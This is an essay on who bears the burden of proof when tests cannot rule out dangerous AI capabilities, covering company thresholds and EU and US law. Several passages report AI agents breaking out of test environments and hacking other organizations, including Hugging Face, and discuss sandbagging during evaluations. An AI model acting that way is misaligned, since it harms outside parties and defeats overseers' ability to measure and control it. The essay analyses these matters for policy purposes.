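Toxicologists have argued about rebutting presumptions for more than forty years. They often have to assume an answer to questions that no experiment can quickly settle, such as whether a chemical that causes tumors in rats also causes them in people. *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, published in 1983 by the US National Research Council, which advised the government on science, identified about 50 points in a cancer assessment where scientists may have to choose between several defensible assumptions.

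The council advised agencies to write down their choices in advance. It described a default as the option that appears to be "the best choice in the absence of data to the contrary". It said agencies should accept new evidence against a default when the science justified it, but did not specify how much evidence that would take.

*Science and Decisions* (2009), a second report from the council, proposed that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) depart from a default only if the alternative is "clearly superior", meaning that its plausibility clearly exceeds that of the default. The report also proposed that the agency state how much any departure changes the estimated risk.

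Kidney tumors in male rats are an example of a successful rebuttal. In 1991 the EPA accepted that some chemicals, including a citrus oil called d-limonene, cause these tumors through a protein that male rats produce in large amounts and people don't. Anyone claiming this exception has to show, for each chemical, that the protein builds up in the rats' kidney cells and that the damage follows the known course.

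This evidence explains why the danger seen in rats shouldn't appear in people. A score of 40 comes with no such explanation, which is probably why Anthropic's policy asked its staff to explain their test results. A developer could come closest by showing that the model fails at a step every known attack route requires, and still fails after fine-tuning on that step. But someone might still find a route that avoids that step.

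The "clearly superior" test also fits capability thresholds badly. Toxicologists usually choose defaults that have reasonable scientific support, so it makes sense to drop one when another assumption is clearly more plausible. But a presumption that a model is dangerous may rest mainly on how bad it would be to wrongly assume the model is safe. Suppose everyone agrees that a model has a 25% chance of having the ability. It is then three times as likely to lack the ability as to have it, so assuming absence is arguably "clearly superior". Yet the expected loss is 25 for open release and less than 9 for release with safeguards. A regulator with these losses should keep the presumption until every credible estimate of the probability is below about 6%.

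The 2009 report also criticized unwritten defaults. The EPA often left poorly studied chemicals out of its assessments, which had the same effect as assuming they were harmless. Similarly, a company that releases a model without testing for an ability in effect assumes the model lacks it.

Defaults are useful partly because evidence can take a long time to gather. When the 2009 report appeared, the EPA had been assessing the solvent trichloroethylene since the 1980s and still hadn't finished. AI developers work much faster, but their models also go out of date sooner.

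### What the companies presumed

Anthropic first applied its presumption in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. *Activating ASL3 protections* reported that Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3. Anthropic said that acting anyway let it develop and test the protections "before we needed them". It might remove them if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

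Anthropic was ready to act because it had started work on the safeguards earlier. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it began preparing for later models when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't require the safeguards.

The safeguards also imposed a fairly small burden. Filters checked prompts and answers for a narrow class of weapons information and needed only a moderate amount of extra computing, though Anthropic expected them to block some legitimate requests. More than 100 security controls protected the weights, including limits on how fast data could leave the company's secure systems. Because the weights are a very large file, a thief would need a lot of time or a conspicuous amount of bandwidth. In the terms of the example, little would be lost if the safeguards proved needless, which makes it easier to presume that the model has the ability.

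OpenAI has done the same several times. In July 2025, it treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it lacked definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It again lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but couldn't rule it out.

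Astra's case was similar at first. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that recent tests and expert assessments meant "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". A model reaches the Critical level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

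OpenAI concluded only 25 days later that Astra did meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training. It built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, during which Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, the model broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI released Astra in September with safeguards and restricted access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

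| Date | Model | Threshold | What the company knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Weapons help for people with basic training | Not determined | Anthropic added safeguards and kept them for later models |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, biology and chemistry | No definitive evidence | OpenAI added safeguards |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cybersecurity | Could not rule it out | OpenAI added safeguards |
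| August 2026 | Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Could not rule it out | OpenAI confirmed the ability 25 days later |

Testers could settle Astra's case quickly because it had the ability. If Astra had failed, OpenAI might have spent months on further tests and still been unable to rule the ability out. A presumption that a model has an ability is therefore much easier to confirm than to rebut.

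Astra also shows that a presumption can delay a developer's work, but it is hard to tell how much of the delay the presumption caused. OpenAI reported on August 18 that a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold, and that it was delaying its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Part of the delay came from a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. OpenAI was tightening its security for that reason as well.

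### The strain on Anthropic's thresholds

AI R&D-4, the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for AI research, was the ability to do the job of an entry-level remote researcher. If a model reached it, the policy required an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from a model with harmful goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, though it was becoming difficult to rule out that the model had reached it. The company also published a report that day on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. It had promised such reports for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic thus officially presumed that the model lacked the ability, but did some of the work that would be required if the model had it. That is a sensible way to handle doubt, but outsiders who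 read only the official finding would not have known about it.

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy, writing that preset capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. It described a "zone of ambiguity" for biology. Its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

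A trial published the same month had this problem. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks modeled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 people with AI help, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant.

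The AI group did somewhat better on most of the tasks. For example, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the help might have lowered people's chances somewhat or more than doubled them.

The trial was also too small to settle the matter for the full set of tasks, because so few people completed them all. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, it would have needed about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as it had. Neither a company nor a critic could use these results to rebut a presumption about the ability, whether it was presumed present or absent. Hong and colleagues had also tested models from mid-2025, and Anthropic had released at least two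 newer ones by the time the results appeared.

### Written arguments in place of levels

Version 3 of the policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For each threshold, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. Older versions listed required safeguards for each level, an approach Anthropic now calls "overly rigid" for future models. Anthropic itself promises to keep its ASL-3 protections, or stronger ones, against chemical and biological weapons.

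Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report on its public models and some internal ones. In each report, the company must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, state whether it thinks a model has crossed a threshold, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. If the decision depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report.

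The default changed along with the format. Under the 2025 policy, if the question of a model's AI research ability was unanswered, Anthropic treated the threshold as crossed. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still used it in its September system card for Mythos 5.1. It counts the threshold as crossed if the company "determines" either that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress has at least doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. If Anthropic can't determine whether the rate has doubled, the threshold stays uncrossed.

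Another threshold in the same policy works the opposite way. It applies to models with enough access and skill that it is "plausible" they could carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences, so the developer has to make its argument while it is still unclear whether they could. Anthropic expects the first such arguments to be simple and to rely mostly on what the model can't do.

Anthropic treats its strongest models as having crossed the lower of its two biology thresholds, now called CB-1, which concerns known weapons. The upper threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons, and a model reaches it if it could replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In July, it reached the same conclusions about Claude Opus 5 on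 both thresholds. In September, it found that Mythos 5.1 was also below CB-2, again "with some uncertainty", and released the public version, Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that month, Anthropic again treated the model as having crossed CB-1.

The CB-2 judgments depend largely on null results. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that most of the CB-2 conclusion rested on the model's failure to give good strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and reliable technical guidance when people tested it. These failures are evidence, but the test sessions are expensive to repeat, and other experts might get more out of the model. Anthropic therefore presumes that the ability is present at CB-1 but, in practice, that it is absent at CB-2 until its own staff decide otherwise.

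The treatment differs for a practical reason. Anthropic already had the safeguards for CB-1. For CB-2, it recommends that the industry protect model weights against even well-resourced attackers, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard alone. If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses and to recommend ways for governments to detect and respond to the threat.

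### Do presumptions pile up?

One objection to presuming that abilities are present is that the presumption eventually covers every model. Suppose a developer tests for ten dangerous abilities and has an 80% chance of ruling out each one. If the tests are independent, it has an 11% chance of ruling out all ten, so about nine in ten models would come under at least one presumption. Later models also inherit the presumption. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card for those models, argues that Mythos 5.1 is at least as capable as Mythos 5 in dangerous areas, so it must "automatically" count as CB-1.

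That result isn't wrong in itself. If Opus 4 had reached the threshold, later and stronger models should be covered too. Safeguards that block only weapons information also have very little effect on most users, so it may be reasonable to apply them to every leading model. This reply is weaker for expensive safeguards, and for small developers that can't afford a round-the-clock security team.

Presuming that a model has crossed one threshold can also lead to presuming that it has crossed the next. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a company that presumed one threshold crossed had to rule out the next one, using the same kind of tests that had just failed to settle the lower one. If those tests kept failing to settle the question, the company would eventually reach a level for which it couldn't build the safeguards. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organization RAND says that security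 against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". At that level, the presumption would again amount to a ban, and the company would have to stop, find a way to argue that the threshold isn't crossed, or change the rule, as Anthropic did.

A regulator could limit the problem by giving every presumption a review date and requiring the developer to publish what evidence would end it. The developer could then drop safeguards that had become pointless, for instance because the same information was available from older public models. But a presumption that expired automatically after a year would reward a developer for waiting, so reviewers have to consider the evidence before ending it.

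### Does a precautionary call persuade anyone else?

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help convince other companies and governments to act. But its doubt made for "a weak external case", because a company that says it isn't sure whether its model is dangerous gives competitors little reason to spend money on safeguards. Its caution may also have hidden the evidence, since if the safeguards work, nobody misuses the model, and critics can point to the lack of harm.

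Precautionary calls have had some influence anyway. Anthropic reports that some other companies have adopted similar filters for biological weapons. Astra is a better example because OpenAI made its precautionary call first and then published concrete evidence that others could weigh. Where abilities remain in doubt, a company would probably persuade more people by publishing the range of probabilities its experts consider credible than by announcing that it is acting as if the model has those abilities. A regulator that applied the same presumption to every company wouldn't need to convince each one, but it would still have to justify the rule to lawmakers.

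### Can a company be trusted with its own presumption?

The most serious objection is that the company writes the rule, applies it and can change it when it becomes inconvenient. Critics can point to two changes Anthropic made in 2025. In March, it dropped a promise to define tests for each new safety level by the time it had developed models at the level below. In May, eight days before it turned on the ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, arguing that the dangers in question didn't depend on such insiders.

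Treating a model "as if" it had reached a capability threshold can make it harder to tell whether a company has kept a promise. In the discussion under *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, one reader wondered whether Anthropic had technically avoided breaking an earlier commitment, since it had never determined that Opus 4 reached the threshold. A presumption should therefore trigger every duty that a confirmed finding would, unless the rule names the exceptions in advance.

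The change to the upper biology threshold is more troubling. In 2025, a model met it if it could "substantially uplift" the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. Since May 2026, a model has had to be able to replace the scarce experts. The next month, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet judged it below the threshold. This suggests that Anthropic would at least have struggled to rule out that the model met the 2025 threshold. Anthropic says the new wording matches the threat better, which may be true, since a program can get a lot of help from a model without being able to make a new weapon. But a company that wanted to avoid a threshold could make the same change and give the same reason.

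Williams and Freund make the case for the other side in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The old commitments were always conditional, because a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. The prospect of a pause or very costly safeguards also gave the company a reason not to declare a threshold crossed. Williams and Freund think an honest statement of what the company will do is better than a promise it won't keep, and they value the Risk Reports. But they describe the company as "grading its own homework", and they worry that dropping the commitment to pause makes it more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

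Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the change broke promises people had relied on for important decisions, and that the new policy is built around flexibility. OpenAI may face the same criticism, because it announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework in the same post that described the drawbacks of treating Astra as possibly Critical. Revising the rules after new experience is reasonable, but OpenAI was doing so while the rules were delaying its own model.

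Some of Anthropic's newer procedures limit its discretion. It must publish every change to the policy, and its board must approve each one in consultation with the oversight trust. The trust can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions about the models were right.

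## Who bears the doubt under present law?

A statute could settle for every developer what happens to a model that scores 40 against a threshold of 50, and companies couldn't rewrite it as they can their own policies when those become inconvenient. Legislators mostly haven't passed such a law. Courts and lawmakers have dealt with the same kind of doubt about chemicals and nuclear waste, and who bore it depended on the wording of the law.

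### Older hazards that nobody could measure

Benzene, an industrial solvent, causes leukemia in people who breathe enough of it. In the 1970s American employers could expose workers to air containing up to 10 parts per million of benzene. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tried to cut the limit to 1 part per million in 1978. It had good evidence of leukemia at much higher exposures but very little at 10 parts per million. For substances that cause cancer, OSHA's policy was to presume that no exposure was safe, leave industry to prove otherwise, and set the limit as low as industry could manage.

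The U.S. Supreme Court threw out the new benzene limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). In the lead opinion, Justice John Paul Stevens read the workplace safety statute to require OSHA to show that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million more likely than not posed a significant risk to health. As a rough guide, he wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly isn't significant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling gasoline vapor might well be. OSHA could lean toward caution when it interpreted the data, as long as reputable scientists supported its assumptions.

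That burden is lighter than it sounds, because the agency has to prove only a risk of harm. For the model that scored 40, the regulator put the chance that it had reached the threshold at 37%, and even the developer put it at 8%. Both are far above one in a thousand, although a court would also want to know how likely someone is to use the ability. Supporting such a figure with evidence is harder, and OSHA lost because it had not tried to estimate the risk at 10 parts per million.

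Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that the ruling made workers bear the medical uncertainty, although Congress had passed the statute to protect them. OSHA then made the estimate by extrapolating from workers with higher exposures. It expected about 95 extra leukemia deaths per 1,000 workers exposed to 10 parts per million over a working lifetime, and it adopted the limit of 1 part per million in 1987, nine years after its first attempt. An AI regulator would find that step harder, because OSHA knew how many heavily exposed workers had died, while a regulator looking at a score of 40 would know only how far tests had understated other models.

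Three years after the benzene ruling, the Court let an agency presume that a danger was absent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that long-lived nuclear waste, once sealed in a permanent repository, would release nothing into the environment, although no such repository existed. The Court unanimously upheld the assumption in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Commission had considered and disclosed the uncertainty, and some of its other figures probably overstated releases. Justice O'Connor wrote that a reviewing court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

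The difference comes mostly from the statutes. Stevens read the workplace law as requiring a finding of significant risk before OSHA could act, while the environmental law in *Baltimore Gas* required the Commission only to consider and disclose the effects. Whether an American agency regulating AI models could choose its own presumption would therefore depend on its statute.

The European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, has applied since 2007 and splits the doubt between companies and the authorities. Article 5 is headed "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it, with more data for larger quantities. This is a burden of production, so a missing file keeps the substance off the market, but ambiguous results in a complete file generally don't. To restrict a registered substance, the authorities have to show an unacceptable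 risk.

For listed substances of very high concern, the company also bears the burden of proof. To get an authorization, it must show either that it adequately controls the risk or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. In *Sweden v Commission* (2019), a case about lead pigments in paint, the EU's General Court gave an unusually clear rule for resolving scientific doubt. If doubt about alternatives remains after everyone has submitted evidence, the applicant has not met its burden and the Commission must refuse the authorization.

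### The EU's presumption about training compute

Article 51 of the *EU AI Act* also resolves doubt against the company, but only on the preliminary question of whether a model carries systemic risk. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The law treats such a model as carrying systemic risk, and its provider must then evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

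The provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of a model crossing that line or of learning that it will. With the notice, it may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Under Article 52, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the Commission must reject the arguments if they fall short and the provider can't demonstrate the absence of systemic risk. The provider must therefore produce the evidence and persuade the Commission, and if the question stays open, the model is still classed as posing systemic risk.

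Weak testing can't understate a model's training compute, because the developer can add up the operations without testing the model. That makes compute a convenient trigger, but it misses capability that people add without much further training. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^24 operations, and better tools and prompts then improve it as much as five times the compute would. On tests where that holds, the model performs like one trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations, yet the presumption doesn't apply to it.

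The law's drafters anticipated some of this. The recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, another law firm, calls for adjusting the threshold as algorithms improve and supplementing it with benchmarks. The Commission may also designate a smaller model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists, but it then has to make the case for doing so. Using benchmark scores would bring back the problem of under-elicitation, which the articles on classification don't mention.

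The presumption for models above the compute threshold only determines which developers have to find out whether their models could help someone build a weapon. The models themselves aren't presumed to have that ability.

### The Code of Practice

Independent experts drew up the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which describes how companies should find this out, and the EU published it in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, covers the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing is voluntary, and the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A company that doesn't sign still has to meet the AI Act's requirements and show by other means that it does.

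Signatories to the Code have an easier way to meet their burden, but they still have one. Under Article 55 of the Act, only a formal European standard gives a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company complies with the law. The Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, overstates signatories' position when it writes that they gain this presumption.

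The strongest phrase about doubt is in the Code's opening recitals. Signatories accept that they will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods, "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" with less advanced ones. This is a rule about methods, not a ban on releasing any model whose danger nobody has ruled out. Because a model's failure on a test gives only a lower bound on its ability, the exception will mostly help developers of models too weak to cause concern.

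Another recital endorses the precautionary principle for risks where scientific data don't yet permit a complete assessment, a description that fits the elicitation gap well. But it concludes only that developers should take trends in adoption and research into account when they identify risks. It doesn't say whether a developer with an inconclusive test may release the model.

Measure 4.1 comes closer to an answer. For each major risk, the developer defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with an "appropriate" safety margin that takes uncertainty into account. Examples of that uncertainty include "under-elicitation of model evaluations", the historical accuracy of similar assessments, improvements after the test, and safeguards that people get around. The text that Europe's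 regulators use to judge compliance therefore names the elicitation gap, but doesn't give its size or a method for finding it.

The developer whose model scored 40 could set a tier at 50, choose a margin of 5 points, and find the risk acceptable. With a margin of 15, it would have to find the risk unacceptable. Under Measure 4.2, a developer may go ahead only if it has determined that the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model or add safeguards, and then assess the risk again. Formally, then, inconclusive evidence counts against the developer. In practice, though, the developer chooses the margin and judges whether the evidence is inconclusive.

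It must explain that choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report it files before release must justify why the risk is acceptable, give details of the margin, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. It must also describe how testers elicited the model's abilities and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The Office can ask for more. If the text is unclear, a further recital requires every measure to be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, which somewhat helps the Office argue for a wider margin.

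### The Code's elicitation standard

Appendix 3 sets the most developed standard for testing effort in any text with legal weight. Testers must use at least state-of-the-art techniques that minimize both under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by sandbagging. Its examples are the usual elicitation methods, from prompts to fine-tuning. At a minimum, testers must draw out as much from the model as the relevant misusers could, and give it the tools it will have in expected use.

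Samwald and colleagues also say that testers should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering support to fix bugs and refusals that would artificially lower the score. They consider twenty business days appropriate for most risks and methods. The developer in the running example took eight weeks, which is twice as long.

The standard is vaguer about the attacker. For protecting model weights, the Code defines an outside threat as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, but it has no equivalent definition of the misuser whom testers must match. A developer could therefore have its testers match an amateur when the AI Office had a criminal group in mind. The requirement to use the state of the art limits this, because it applies whoever the attacker is.

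Developers must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, with two exceptions. Under one, a developer that searches early and finds none may go ahead without them, but it must count their absence as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is one of the few places where the Code counts missing evidence against the developer.

The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed, or one that was on the market before the chapter appeared. The new model must score no higher than the old one on light benchmarks, within a negligible margin, and have no known difference that would materially raise the risk. This comparison cancels out under-elicitation only if both models have the same gap. Suppose the old model scored 42 with a gap of 3, and the new one scores 40 with a gap of 12 because it makes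 better use of large token budgets. The old model's latent capability is 45 and the new one's is 52, so the model that looks safer is over the threshold. The Code also calls for "a sufficiently wide safety margin" in these comparisons, but the reasons given are measurement error and missing information, not under-elicitation.

### Enforcement in Europe

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Providers of models released before August 2025 have another year to comply, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

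The burden shifts to the Commission once it wants to intervene. Under Article 93 of the Act, it can demand safeguards if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the model reaches 50, but it needs more than the fact that nobody has ruled this out. Its case is easier if the developer tested badly, because it could then argue that the developer failed in its duty to evaluate the model. It could judge the testing against the Code's elicitation standard without knowing what the model can do.

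The AI Office may not have enough staff to use its enforcement powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 people days before those powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarized an open letter in which several civil society groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups called for the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing and test results.

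The first cases concern AI agents that, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, broke out of test environments in the summer and hacked other organizations. Stanciuc reports that in early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over these incidents, though its official position was that it was still assessing the companies' replies. The Act exempts research, so lawyers dispute whether it covers incidents during testing. Nobody has yet asked the Commission or a European court to decide whether a null result was good enough.

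### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no equivalent of the Code's elicitation standard. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. The word "elicit" appears only in the definition of a reportable incident, which excludes deception that testers provoked on purpose.

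The developer produces the evidence and also writes the standard for it. If its framework calls for an afternoon of testing, the developer complies with a score of 40 obtained in an afternoon. The statute does not ban releasing a model whose tests were inconclusive.

One provision could still apply when a developer reports a null result from careless testing. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that wrote "our model cannot do this" after an afternoon's work might have trouble meeting the reasonableness condition, but would be fairly safe writing "our model did not do this in our tests". The state's attorney general, who enforces the law, would have to bring the case.

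New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern from January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), the act requires publishing a safety framework and reporting critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The text that the legislature first passed in 2025 would also have forbidden the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have forced courts to decide how much doubt is unreasonable. The governor and legislators later negotiated a version closer to California's.

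Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds a yearly independent audit for large developers from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a July 2026 note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the first such requirement in any state. How much the audit would help with the model that scored 40 depends on what auditors examine. An audit of whether the developer followed its own framework would expose skipped tests and invented staff hours. It wouldn't show whether the framework required enough elicitation unless auditors could also criticize the framework itself.

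### Federal measures

The federal government has asked for access to models without saying what it will conclude from testing them. According to Lawfare's October 2026 article on the Trump administration's "de facto" licensing system, a June executive order calls for a voluntary framework under which the government can examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

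An inconclusive test under this framework has no formal consequences for the developer, because taking part is voluntary. In practice the government can stop a release for its own reasons, and the developer then bears any doubt officials have. A developer can't prepare evidence for a standard it hasn't seen, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

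Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to a Reuters report that month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. These commitments carry out a voluntary accord the companies signed with President Trump in September. Nothing announced so far settles whether an auditor should accept a null result, or what a company should do if the auditor won't.

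### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that would settle the question. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

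| Legal text | Who must produce evidence | Who loses if it is inconclusive | Under-elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, compute presumption | Provider | Provider, which then has extra duties | Not mentioned |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer | Developer, by its own judgment | Named in the safety margin and the elicitation standard |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Developer, under its own framework | Not stated, so release can go ahead | No standard |
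| Illinois SB 315 | Developer, with yearly audits from 2028 | Not stated, so release can go ahead | No standard reported |
| Federal testing framework | Developer, if it takes part | Not public | Not public |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Government, in court | Government | Not in the reported terms |

Under the draft bill, the model that scored 40 would stay on sale unless the government had evidence of its own. This is a much heavier burden than the one OSHA failed to meet over benzene, where it needed to show a significant risk and could rely on cautious assumptions. A regulator who saw a 37% chance that the model had reached the threshold might call that risk significant, but would struggle to call it imminent, because nobody had seen the model do anything dangerous. Anthropic's 2025 policy put the same doubt on Anthropic.

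There is a reasonable case for involving a judge. The June withdrawal showed that officials can take a model off the market without a public standard, and a court would at least have to hear the developer and give reasons. But a court could require the government to prove a significant risk rather than an imminent one, and it could make the developer hand over its elicitation records. According to The Next Web, safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

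OpenAI's Astra shows how much the word "imminent" matters. Under the draft bill, a government could hardly have won a court order during the 25 days when OpenAI could not rule out critical hacking abilities. The government would have had a much stronger case once OpenAI confirmed those abilities, but it would have depended on OpenAI to run the tests and share the results.

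## Which rules reward a developer for testing hard?

Under Anthropic's draft bill, a court would probably rely mostly on the developer's own tests. The developer reports the results and decides how hard its testers try, so a burden rule affects how much anyone learns about a model as well as what happens to it.

A factory that measures its own waste water gains less from measuring badly than an AI developer gains from testing badly. Suppose the factory buys a worse instrument, and the standard uncertainty doubles from 1.5 to 3. The guard band between the pass mark and the legal limit of 50 doubles too, so the pass mark drops from 47 to 44. Water with a true level of 48, which is legal, now passes 9% of the time instead of 25%. Under simple acceptance, which has no guard band, illegal water still passes less than half the time, because noise pushes readings up as often as down.

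Under-elicitation only pushes scores down. In the earlier effort curve, the model scored 25 after one staff-week and 40 after eight. A developer that stopped after one would have saved seven staff-weeks and reported a model that looked safer. A developer that barely tests at all will get a null result almost every time, even from a dangerous model.

This can happen without dishonesty. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) describes how a team on a tight deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false positive, then use its remaining effort to justify the dismissal. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that companies design evaluations to confirm that a product is ready to launch rather than to find as many failures as possible.

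### What each test costs the developer

In this invented example, a light test costs the developer 1 unit and detects a dangerous ability 20% of the time when the model has it. A heavy test costs 5 units and detects it 80% of the time. Safeguards cost 20 units, and the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has the ability.

Under a lenient rule, any null result lets the developer release the model without safeguards. The light test has a 10% chance of finding the ability (half of 20%), which adds 2 to its cost on average, for a total of 3. The heavy test has a 40% chance of finding it, which adds 8, for a total of 13, so the developer chooses the light test.

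Under a strict rule, the developer must install safeguards unless a heavy test finds nothing. The heavy test still costs 13 on average, but skipping it now costs 20.

| Developer's choice | Average cost, lenient rule | Average cost, strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 20 | 20 |
| Light test | 3 | 21 |
| Heavy test | 13 | 13 |

A developer loses more from what a heavy test may find than from the price of the test. Under the lenient rule, the developer would still lose 8 by choosing the heavy test even if the government paid for it, so a subsidy alone would not stop the developer from choosing the light test.

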